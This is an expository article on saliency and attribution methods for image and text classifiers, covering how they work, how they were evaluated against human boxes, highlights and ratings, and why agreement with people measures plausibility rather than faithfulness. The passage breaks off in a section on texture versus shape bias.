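# The turn away from human-judgement benchmarks for interpretability methods, and the sanity checks behind it

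## What a saliency map is and what it would mean for one to be right

Interpretability research studies how trained machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. One of its most common tools is the saliency map, which scores each pixel or word of an input for its importance to the model's output. A saliency method, or attribution method, produces such a map from a trained model and an input. Researchers proposed dozens of these methods in the 2010s and often judged them with human-judgement benchmarks, which score an explanation by its agreement with what people mark, expect or prefer. A map for a photograph of a dog did well if the highest-scoring pixels fell on the dog. Confidence in that practice weakened when Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some widely used methods give nearly the same map for a trained network and for a copy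 with random weights. How damaging that finding is depends on what a correct map would be, which is hard to state.

### The classifier and its class score

An image classifier is a function from the pixel values of an image to one number per class. Most early work on saliency maps concerns convolutional networks. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes their standard layout. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the output of the layer below, then applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Some layers also keep only the largest response in each small neighbourhood. The top layer produces a score for each class, and a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

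The entries of the filters are the network's weights. Training changes them in many small steps that reduce the gap between the network's outputs and the correct labels. Zeiler and Fergus trained their network on 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Whatever the network has learned is stored in these weights, and the same layout with different weights computes a different function.

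S(x) is the score a network gives one chosen class on the image x, before the softmax. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred this raw score to the probability, because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall. They posed the problem that later saliency methods inherited, which is to rank the pixels of a given image by their influence on S(x), for one class and one trained network. Part of the motive was the suspicion that a network could label a photograph correctly without having picked up the object. As Zeiler and Fergus pointed out, it may have picked up only the surroundings in which such objects tend to appear.

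### The main methods

Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear model, S(x) = w·x + b, where each pixel has one weight and, on their reading, the size of the weight is the pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to any particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the partial derivatives of the score. This gives the **gradient** map:

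E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Each entry measures how fast the score changes as one input value changes slightly. Backpropagation, which calculates derivatives layer by layer from the output back to the input, computes all the entries in a single pass. For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value among a pixel's three channels.

A derivative measures only the effect of small changes around the current input, so it can miss an input's contribution where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-variable example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. **Gradient times input**, the product xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ for each input value, has the same problem because it is also zero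 there.

Their own remedy, **integrated gradients**, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, typically a black image. It adds up the gradients along the straight line from one to the other:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example above, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. The scores always sum to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral.

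Two further methods alter the backward pass itself. Zeiler and Fergus designed the **DeconvNet** to project the activity of a unit inside the network back down to pixels, by running the layers in reverse. Simonyan and colleagues showed that its calculation matches the gradient everywhere except at the ReLUs. **Guided backpropagation**, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced, combines the two treatments. Let a be the number that entered a ReLU on the forward pass, and R the signal that arrives at it from above on the backward pass. The rules are:

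- gradient: pass R down if a > 0, otherwise pass 0;
- DeconvNet: pass R down if R > 0, otherwise pass 0;
- guided backpropagation: pass R down if both a > 0 and R > 0, otherwise pass 0.

Some made-up numbers show the difference.

| a (forward) | R (backward) | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | −6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
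| −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row matters most because a signal of −6 means that the unit was active and that its activity pulled the class score down. The gradient keeps this negative signal, while the other two rules discard it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, consider this inability to register negative influence a clear drawback of both rules. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their method produces an "imputed" gradient at the input, not the derivative of the network's score.

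**Grad-CAM**, which Selvaraju and colleagues presented in *Grad-CAM* (2016), stops the backward pass early, at the last convolutional layer. Call the grid of responses from that layer's k-th filter Aᵏ. The method averages the derivative ∂S/∂Aᵏ over all Z positions in the grid to get one number per filter, and then uses these numbers to weight the grids:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

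The grid at that depth has far fewer cells than the image has pixels, so the map is coarse. **Guided Grad-CAM** enlarges this map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, with the guided backpropagation map, which supplies all the fine detail in the result.

**SmoothGrad**, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues in *SmoothGrad* (2017), is a wrapper that fits around any of the methods above. It makes N copies of the image, adds fresh random noise gᵢ to each, computes a map E for every copy and averages them:

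E_SG(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ E(x + gᵢ)

Three other methods recur in this literature. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, keeping the total constant. LIME hides parts of the input at random, records the model's outputs, and fits a linear model to them, using its coefficients as the scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, scoring each feature by its average contribution to the output across all possible orders of adding the features.

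### One model, two answers

A model with two weights is enough to make these methods disagree. Take

f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ at x = (1, 2),

so that the output is 3 − 4 = −1. The gradient is (3, −2), here and at every other input, because the slope of a linear function never changes. Gradient times input is (3 × 1, −2 × 2) = (3, −4). Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) multiplies the same constant slopes by the distances 1 and 2, and also arrives at (3, −4). Those two scores sum to −1, the output, as completeness requires.

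These three reasonable methods therefore give two different answers. The gradient ranks x₁ first by size, and the other two methods rank x₂ first. Neither answer is a mistake, because they measure different things. The gradient measures how much the output changes per unit of each input, while gradient times input measures how much each input contributes to the output. Both readings of a linear model have support in the literature. Simonyan and colleagues take the size of the weight as the importance, while Sundararajan and colleagues observe that practitioners who debug linear models usually look at the weight multiplied by the feature's value.

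The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of method. If the baseline moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1), integrated gradients returns (0, −2). The first input now scores zero because it does not differ from the baseline, and the total is −2, the difference between f(1, 2) = −1 and f(1, 1) = 1. In images, a black baseline likewise gives every pure black pixel a score of zero, even if the network identifies pandas by their black patches.

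In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of this family of methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that many disagreements between methods come from different choices of this kind. They cite work by Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

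### Plausibility and faithfulness

If methods disagree, people need a standard for choosing between them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computed. A map can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out.

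A saliency map can be plausible without being correct. For example, a network might learn to recognise teapots from a catalogue in which every teapot stands on a checked tablecloth, so that its teapot score depends only on the checks. A saliency method that ignores the network and traces the outline of the largest object in the photograph would highlight the teapot's spout, handle and lid. Most viewers would immediately accept this map as an account of how the network recognises teapots, even though none of the highlighted parts affects the score.

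A saliency map can be faithful and still look wrong to a person, as it might for a network that sorts photographs of two species of moth. One museum supplied all the pictures of the first species, and its scanner left a faint bright line down the left edge of each image. The network relies on this line, which is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the data but has no proper connection with it. An accurate map would highlight a thin strip of empty background and leave the moth dark. An entomologist would probably conclude that the saliency method was broken, even though the map correctly showed a fault in the network.

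A map is most useful in the second case, since a developer who already trusts the network has less need of an explanation. A plausible map also does the most harm in that case.

### Why there is usually no answer key

Both of those stories included the answer, but for a real network there is usually nowhere to look it up. The training data contain a label for each image, and an annotator can draw a box around the teapot, but neither records which pixels affected the score. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges cannot supply that information either.

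Access to the network does not solve the problem either. Anyone who has the weights can inspect every multiplication the network performs on a given photograph, but nobody could read the full record. Even the ImageNet classifier that Springenberg and colleagues trained, which was small for its day, had a little under 10 million weights. The record would be perfectly faithful, but to get a saliency map, someone has to compress it into one score per pixel, and the network's arithmetic does not determine how.

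Wang and colleagues point out that a map has as many unknown scores as the input has features, but only one prediction to account for, so infinitely many maps fit. In the two-weight model, any pair of the form (a, −1 − a) sums to the output. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, but the model gives it only one score per class. We know everything about the two-weight model and still have two answers, because "importance" has more than one meaning, so ignorance alone does not explain the missing key.

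Sundararajan and colleagues tried to narrow the choice with axioms that any acceptable method should satisfy. One axiom, sensitivity, requires that if the input differs from the baseline in a single feature and the outputs also differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient fails this, as the flat function above shows. Another, implementation invariance, requires identical scores for two networks that give the same output on every input, even if their internals differ. These axioms rule out some methods but still allow more than one. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, whose smaller value determines the output, while the Shapley value gives each input one half. Both pairs of scores sum to the output of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues, who were proposing their own method, concede that preferring one result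 to the other seems "somewhat subjective". Wang and colleagues add that a method might satisfy the accepted axioms and still not yield a useful explanation.

The obvious alternative is to blank out the pixels that the map ranks highest and see whether the score falls. But an image with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish errors caused by altering the image from those caused by faults in the network or in the saliency method. In one of their pictures, a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients marked pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect. The method may have been wrong, or the map may have been right because the network did use the leaf, which is reasonable evidence for that butterfly. A viewer who marks the map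 down for including the leaf is assuming that the network didn't use it.

We can tell that some saliency maps are wrong even without a complete set of correct answers. If we add a third input with a weight of zero to the two-weight model, that input has no effect on the output at any value. People may disagree about whether x₁ or x₂ matters more at (1, 2), but a map that scores the third input highly is wrong whatever "importance" means.

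## 2013 to 2017: maps judged by eye, by annotators' boxes and by raters

Between 2013 and 2017, anyone who proposed a saliency method had to show that its maps were good without a correct map to compare them with. Most evaluations measured agreement, preference or task performance. An agreement test compares a map with something that people marked or said, such as a box drawn around a dog. In a preference test, people say which map they find better or more trustworthy. In a task test, people do a job that has a right answer, such as picking the better of two classifiers, and evaluators check whether the maps help. Agreement and preference tests reward maps for showing what people expected to see, whereas a map with surprising highlights can still do well on a task test if it leads people to the right answer.

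### Inspection by eye

In the earliest evaluations, researchers printed maps next to photographs. Simonyan and colleagues showed gradient maps for randomly selected test photographs from the 2013 ImageNet challenge, an annual image recognition contest. They wrote that one can expect the pixels with the largest derivatives to correspond to the object's location. This expectation is as much about the network as the method, because it holds only if the network identifies the class from the object itself.

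Springenberg and colleagues favoured guided backpropagation because its pictures were sharper. They compared them with those from the plain gradient and the DeconvNet for a handful of photographs, without raters or a score, and reported a "striking difference in image quality". They also called the new reconstructions "significantly more accurate", but their evidence was how clean and recognisable the pictures looked.

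*SmoothGrad* made the inspection more systematic. Like earlier papers, it judged maps by two visual criteria. The first was visual coherence, meaning that the highlights fall on the object, not the background. An inspection of 200 randomly sampled images found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps for some photographs and failed on others, especially those with a uniform background.

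The second criterion was discriminativity. If a photograph contains a monkey and a spoon, the map for "monkey" should concentrate on the monkey and the map for "spoon" on the spoon. The SmoothGrad paper checked this by computing both maps, rescaling each to run from 0 to 1, subtracting one from the other and colouring the result. SmoothGrad again looked best, and guided backpropagation seemed weakest. A method that draws the same outline for every class fails this criterion, even if its maps are tidy.

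Smilkov and colleagues also chose the method's settings by eye. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent seemed to balance sharpness against the structure of the image, and the maps hardly changed beyond 50 noisy copies. Taking absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, and capping the brightest pixels stopped some maps from coming out almost black. The method was therefore tuned for the same visual coherence it was tested on, which makes its win on 200 images less impressive. They acknowledged that the scattered bright pixels in a raw gradient map might be noise or might be central to how the network decides. If they are central, smoothing throws away information, yet the smoothed map is judged better because it looks more coherent.

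Researchers already had an alternative to inspection in 2013. Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of a photograph and recorded how the classifier's output changed, which they could do without judging where the evidence ought to be.

### Boxes and the pointing game

A localisation benchmark checks whether a map falls on the object that people boxed or outlined. Simonyan and colleagues entered their maps in the localisation part of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, which required entries to name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it. A gradient map is a scatter of bright dots, so getting a box from it took several steps. They sampled the object's colours from the photograph at the map's brightest 5 per cent of pixels, and the background's colours at the dimmest 30 per cent. A standard colour-segmentation algorithm then used these samples to divide the photograph into object and background,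 and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of object.

They repeated this for the network's five most likely classes and got a top-5 error of 46.4%, meaning that none of the five guesses was right for that share of the test photographs. This was a good result for a network trained with only class labels, as their entry of the year before, a conventional system with full supervision, had an error of 50.0% on the same data. The winning entry, which was trained for localisation, had an error of 29.9%.

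It is hard to tell how much of the 46.4% error came from the maps. Some of the errors must have been misclassifications, since the network left the right class out of its top five for 17.7% of the validation photographs. On the other hand, the colour segmentation made up for gaps in the maps. Simonyan and colleagues added it because a map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, and a box around that part would have counted as a miss.

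Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, proposed a test with less processing between the map and the score. They called it the pointing game. For each photograph and each object category that appears in it:

1. Give the saliency method the category and compute its map.
2. Find the single point where the map is highest.
3. Count a hit if the point lies on any annotated object of that category, or within 15 pixels of one. Otherwise count a miss.

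The accuracy for a category is

accuracy = hits / (hits + misses),

and the final score is the mean over all categories. Because the method receives the correct category, the classifier's own mistakes do not enter the score.

Zhang and colleagues ran the pointing game on 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 and 40,137 from COCO, two collections of everyday scenes with annotated objects. They also reported results on a difficult subset, in which the target covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. Their method, Excitation Backprop, sends the class signal backwards through positive weights only. A contrastive version subtracts a map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", which removes what the two share.

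The table gives their results for one network, GoogLeNet. The last column comes from a separate test on about 50,000 ImageNet photographs, which used a threshold to turn each map into a box. A box counted as wrong if its overlap with the annotators' box was less than half the area the two boxes covered together.

| Method | VOC accuracy, all / difficult (%) | COCO accuracy, all / difficult (%) | ImageNet box error (%) |
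| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always point at the centre | 69.5 / 42.6 | 27.7 / 19.4 | – |
| Gradient | 79.3 / 61.4 | 42.6 / 36.3 | 41.6 |
| DeconvNet (improved version) | 74.3 / 49.4 | 35.7 / 27.9 | 41.6 |
| LRP | 72.8 / 50.2 | 40.2 / 32.7 | 57.8 |
| Class activation map | 80.8 / 61.9 | 41.6 / 35.0 | 48.1 |
| Excitation Backprop | 79.3 / 60.4 | 43.6 / 37.1 | 38.7 |
| Excitation Backprop, contrastive | 85.1 / 72.3 | 53.8 / 48.3 | 57.0 |

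The first row uses no network and always points at the centre of the image. This scores 69.5% on VOC because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. LRP, tested on another network, CNN-S, scored slightly lower, at 68.1%. A pointing accuracy in the seventies on VOC is therefore weak evidence for a method. The gaps on COCO and the difficult subsets are more informative.

The contrastive method has the best accuracy in every pointing column and nearly the worst box error. Zhang and colleagues explain that maps do better on the box test when they cover the whole object, while the contrastive maps usually pick out only its most distinctive part. That is surely right, but two benchmarks built from the same kind of annotation still rank maps of the same network differently, and neither result shows which map describes the network more accurately.

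A further difficulty is that Zhang and colleagues interpret two of their examples differently, although both would be misses under the rules of the pointing game. In one photograph, the network's map for a sink highlights the faucet because faucets and sinks so often appear together, and they list this as a failure. In another example, the map for the tag "father" concentrates on a child, and they take this as a clue that the classifier had learned to associate fathers with children.

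Their main aim was to find objects with networks that had never trained on boxes, rather than to explain the networks' decisions. An annotator's box is the right standard for finding objects, both there and in the ImageNet challenge. The problem arises when people use a localisation score as evidence that a map explains the network's decision.

### Where people look and what they highlight

A box gives every part of an object equal importance. Several groups collected more detailed records of which parts of an image people use, which allowed a closer comparison with the maps.

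Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, studied models that answer questions about photographs. Some of these models have an attention mechanism, which assigns a weight to each region of the image, and those weights can serve as a saliency map. To find out where people look, Das and colleagues hired about 800 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker saw a blurred photograph, a question and its answer, and used the mouse to sharpen only the regions someone else would need to answer the question. This produced human maps for 58,475 training and 1,374 validation pairs of question and image. A second group of people then answered 78.7% of the questions correctly from the partly sharpened images, compared with 80.0% from the original photographs, so the human maps marked enough of the image for a person to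 answer.

Das and colleagues compared a model's map with a human one by shrinking both to 14 by 14 cells, ranking the cells and correlating the rankings. Two people's maps for the same question had a mean correlation of 0.623, while the best model scored 0.264. A program that predicts where people look when freely viewing a picture scored 0.497 without access to the question. Even an artificial map weighted towards the middle of the image scored 0.458.

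Much of that was centre bias. When Das and colleagues dropped every human map that correlated positively with the artificial one, the eye-movement predictor's correlation with the remaining maps fell to −0.063 and the best model's to 0.114. The model now scored higher, but neither agreed much with the human maps. Their conclusion was about the models, which did not seem to attend to the same regions as people. They also offered the dataset for evaluating machine-generated maps, but a low score in that use is ambiguous, because the map may be wrong or it may correctly show that the model uses different regions.

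For text, the counterpart of a box is a rationale, the set of words that justifies a label. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a two-part system in which a generator selects a few words from a beer review and an encoder predicts the reviewer's star rating from those words alone. Reviewers had rated appearance, smell and palate separately, and for 994 reviews annotators had marked which sentences dealt with which aspect. Lei and colleagues measured precision, the share of selected words that came from a sentence about the right aspect.

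| Method | Appearance (%) | Smell (%) | Palate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear classifier (SVM) | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Generator and encoder | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

All three selected 13 or 14 per cent of the words for appearance and 7 per cent for the others.

How Lei and colleagues chose their reviews before training matters as much as the scores. The ratings for different aspects of a beer had an average correlation of 63.5%, since people who like a beer tend to like everything about it. A model could therefore predict the smell rating quite well from praise of the colour. Its rationale would then accurately show the evidence it used and still score zero for precision. Lei and colleagues picked out between 80,000 and 90,000 reviews per aspect in which the ratings diverged more, and left out taste because its correlation with the overall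 rating stayed above 50%. This made the sentences that people would point to also the best evidence available to the model. An agreement score therefore means considerably more here than in the image benchmarks, which had no equivalent step.

The most explicit human-attention benchmark appeared just after this period. Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, asked ten people to draw around the area most important for recognising the object in each of 100 ImageNet photographs. They added up the ten drawings of each photograph to get a weighted mask. For text, two electrical engineers and two physicians highlighted the important words in articles on electronics and medicine. Mohseni and Ragan scored LIME's explanations of an image classifier against the masks and found a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.58. They took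 the low precision to mean that LIME highlighted irrelevant regions, and hoped that future algorithms would match the annotations more closely.

To correct for shaky hands, the researchers trimmed every drawing to the exact contour of the object, so no background pixel could count as correct, even if all ten people had deliberately circled it.

A larger version by Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, covers 1,100 photographs and 400 texts, with ten annotators for each. It is a benchmark of plausibility, because its comparisons assume that the explanations are already faithful to the model and do not aim to test this.

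### Raters and their intuitions

Other papers asked people about the maps directly. *Grad-CAM* took photographs from PASCAL VOC that contain exactly two annotated categories, made a map for each category, and asked workers which category each map depicted. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation. Each trial has a correct answer, but a worker can find it only by recognising the object in the highlights, so in practice the test measures whether a map agrees with what people expect to see. If a network identified sheep by the grass around them, a faithful map would show grass, and the workers would get it wrong.

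In a second study, on trust, workers saw maps from two networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, along with the name of the object both had predicted, and rated which network seemed more reliable. They rated VGG-16, the better network, slightly more reliable with guided backpropagation and clearly more reliable with Guided Grad-CAM, which had a mean score of +1.27. This study also had an independent right answer, but it was the same on every trial. Any method that produced neater maps for VGG-16 than for AlexNet would therefore pass, whether or not the neatness was related to the difference in reliability.

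*Grad-CAM++* (2017), which presented a modified version of Grad-CAM, measured trust only by asking people to compare the two methods' maps. Thirteen people with no knowledge of deep learning saw 250 photographs, each with one map from each method, and were asked which map best described the object in the image. The new method got 109.69 points and the old one 56.08, with the two about even in the remaining third of cases. The paper interprets this result as greater trust in the network. However, a person can answer the question without considering the network, and a hand-drawn outline of the object would presumably have beaten both maps.

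Researchers still use such votes. In the study accompanying *MorphoSHAP*, a saliency method from September 2026, 43 participants chose its explanation as the best 60.1% of the time across 976 trials.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, used a better kind of agreement test, in which Mechanical Turk workers considered two models simple enough to understand completely. One gave a sickness score that was higher when only one of two symptoms was present. The other was a short story about three men who earned money according to the highest score any of them achieved. The workers divided the credit for the outcome among the symptoms or the men, and their answers matched SHAP's scores much more closely than the scores from LIME or DeepLIFT, another attribution method.

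The SHAP paper openly assumes that good explanations should be consistent with those of "humans who understand that model". An annotator who draws a box around a dog knows nothing about the network, but the workers in the SHAP study knew the model, so their answers were about the model. They judged how to share credit when several inputs act together, which is where integrated gradients and the Shapley value give different results for min(x₁, x₂). It is reasonable to use human intuition to decide what "credit" means, but not to find out what a network with millions of weights computes, and the study did not try to use it for that.

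Mohseni and colleagues tested how well raters judge maps from a real network, using 100 photographs of cats and dogs. Two hundred Mechanical Turk workers rated Grad-CAM maps on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers compared these ratings with the maps' scores on their own benchmark. They found a moderate correlation of 0.428. No participant rated any map below 3, although several maps scored very poorly on the benchmark. In a second round with LIME, participants gave lower ratings than the benchmark scores could account for. Appearance is a likely reason, since LIME's maps look blocky and Grad-CAM's look smooth.

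The raters also marked a map down when it missed part of the animal, but paid less attention when it highlighted background. They were non-experts quickly judging maps of two familiar animals, so the size of this bias may not carry over to other settings. Its direction is still worrying, because highlights on the background are often the only visible sign that a network relies on a spurious feature.

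### Tasks with a right answer

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) and tested it partly by what people could do with it. In one experiment, as Mohseni and Ragan recount, participants saw explanations of two classifiers and had to identify the better one. Their answers can be checked against the classifiers' accuracy on new data. Unlike the vote on Grad-CAM++, this experiment could therefore have shown that people drew the wrong conclusion from an explanation they liked.

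In their best-known study, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. They then showed participants ten of its predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the other two misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky in snow.

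Before seeing the explanations, more than a third of the participants trusted the classifier. A little under half mentioned snow as something it might be using, though all of them also speculated about other patterns. Trust dropped substantially after they saw the explanations.

The explanation of the misclassified husky would have failed an agreement test. Its highlights lay on the snow, so it would have counted as a miss in the pointing game and had a precision near zero against Mohseni and Ragan's trimmed masks. Yet it was correct, and it was useful because people did not expect a classifier that distinguishes two animals to rely on snow. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, and a classifier trained on 20 hand-picked photographs is an easy case. The study also shows only what people do with an accurate explanation. It does not measure how often LIME produces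 one for an ordinary network.

In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who was also one of the authors of *SmoothGrad*, proposed a classification of evaluations that much of the field adopted. Mohseni and Ragan summarise its categories:

- **application-grounded** evaluation, in which experts use the explanations in their real work;
- **human-grounded** evaluation, in which people who are usually not experts do a simplified task;
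- **functionally grounded** evaluation, in which a formal definition of interpretability stands in for people and nobody takes part.

The classification orders evaluations by realism and cost, so one category can include both tests of expectation and tests of performance. For example, the vote on Grad-CAM++ and the husky study are both human-grounded, but only the husky study had a fact about the classifier to check people's answers against. The pointing game is close to the functionally grounded category because it needs no participants when it runs, but it scores maps against outlines that people drew.

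### Why researchers used these tests

Cost was one reason. Computer-vision researchers had already collected the boxes and outlines to train and test object detectors, so Zhang and colleagues could score their methods on more than 45,000 photographs without recruiting anyone. New annotations were also cheap. Mohseni and colleagues paid $0.40 for a batch of ten photographs and two warm-up examples, so ten annotators for each of 1,000 photographs cost about $400 in wages. Researchers can reuse the masks to score any number of new methods, whereas they have to run a new rating study for each one. An experiment like the husky study requires a specially built classifier and participants who have not yet seen the explanations.

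Another good argument for human evaluation was that explanations exist for people. Mohseni and colleagues reason that if the goal is for people to understand models, people have to be part of the evaluation. A perfectly faithful map that nobody can read is of no use to a doctor or a developer, and only people can test whether a map is readable.

Finally, there were few alternatives to human judgement because there was no ground truth for which features a network used. Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected to one alternative, blanking out pixels. An annotator's outline of a dog was at least public, repeatable and independent of whoever had invented the method. It was also a fair substitute for ground truth if the network recognised dogs by the same features as the annotator.

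## Why agreement with people assumes that models use human-like features

An annotator's outline of a horse can only test a saliency map if knowledge about horses also tells us something about the network that classifies the photograph. Papers that use such outlines rarely spell out the connection, but it takes four steps:

1. People know which features of an input matter for the task.
2. The model performs the task accurately.
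3. An accurate model therefore uses the features that people know to matter.
4. A correct map of the model therefore highlights those features, and a map that highlights something else is worse.

If accurate models use the features people know about, correct maps will show those features. But accuracy does not establish which features a model uses, because a model can produce the right labels using many different features.

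### What people know about a task

People agree fairly well on which parts of an everyday object identify it. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, drew on ClickMe, a game in which a player reveals the important parts of a photograph until a neural network recognises the object. The game had produced maps of these parts for 196,499 ImageNet photographs. When Fel and colleagues split the players randomly into two halves, the halves' maps had a mean rank correlation of 0.66. Players tended to pick out the faces of animals and the working parts of tools.

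The regions people mark as important are not always the ones they use. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which participants ranked 50 segments of a scene by their relevance to its category. They put the main object first and neglected its surroundings. A second group then saw the segments one at a time and tried to work out the category. They needed fewer segments when a saliency method had chosen the order than when people had, apparently because the method's order included more of the context. Müller and colleagues suspect that the ranking task itself pushed people towards the object. In another study they discuss, however, researchers made maps by tracking people's eyes as they told apart two similar species of bird. A network could classify the birds from a smaller visible area when these maps selected it than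 when saliency methods did.

People know a good deal about what identifies a horse or a bird, but much less about any particular collection of horse photographs. A model learns whatever predicts the label in its training data, and someone who outlines one horse at a time is unlikely to notice a pattern that runs across thousands of pictures.

### Equal accuracy from different evidence

Researchers can easily check a model's accuracy on photographs kept out of training, but it is harder to infer from that accuracy which features the model uses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) showed this with two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, one of the collections used for the pointing game. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that gathers statistics about small image patches and passes them to a linear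 model. The other was a deep network first trained on ImageNet. Their average precision on horses was 80.45% and 81.60% respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The network's LRP maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps concentrated on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright watermark. The watermark went unnoticed for almost a decade in the collection of 9,963 photographs.

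The maps led Lapuschkin and colleagues to the watermark, but they then tested its effect by editing images, so their conclusion does not depend on trusting the maps. When they removed the watermark from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer classified the photograph as a horse. When they pasted the watermark into a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier's answer changed to "horse". Removing the watermark from the horse photograph barely changed the deep network's response. The edits changed only a small corner of each image, so unnatural-looking images are unlikely to explain the results.

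The Fisher vector classifier also recognised boats by the water beneath them, and it labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. The deep network had a similar fault, partly identifying aeroplanes by strips of plain blue at the edges of the photographs. These strips appeared when Lapuschkin and colleagues made the photographs square by repeating the pixels at their edges. They had looked through maps for all 20 categories without noticing the fault, and found it only after a program had grouped the maps by similarity.

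### Texture, shape and invisible patterns

Even a model that relies on the object may use it differently from a person. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, then chose one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

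A box benchmark would miss this difference, because an animal's outline and its skin lie in the same part of the picture. Geirhos and colleagues also tested a network that cannot combine information over areas larger than 9 by 9 pixels. Its top five guesses included the right class for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A patch of that size is too small to show the outline of a horse, so a network can reach most of the ordinary network's accuracy without using overall shape.

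In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the claim about texture. They point out that the second object's texture covered the background of the mixed images, which strengthened the texture signal. The textures also carried colour and pieces of outline. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

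Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time, rather than using conflicting cues, and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted local shape by cutting each photograph into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffling the pieces, and reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely keeps edges. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the same 800 photographs. The last two columns of the table show accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

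| | Accuracy on originals (%) | Kept with shape disrupted (%) | Kept with texture reduced (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.9 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 95.4 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 93.1 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| EfficientNet | 85.6 | 24.0 | 89.2 |
| Swin Transformer | 94.5 | 71.3 | 90.6 |
| CLIP | 93.6 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

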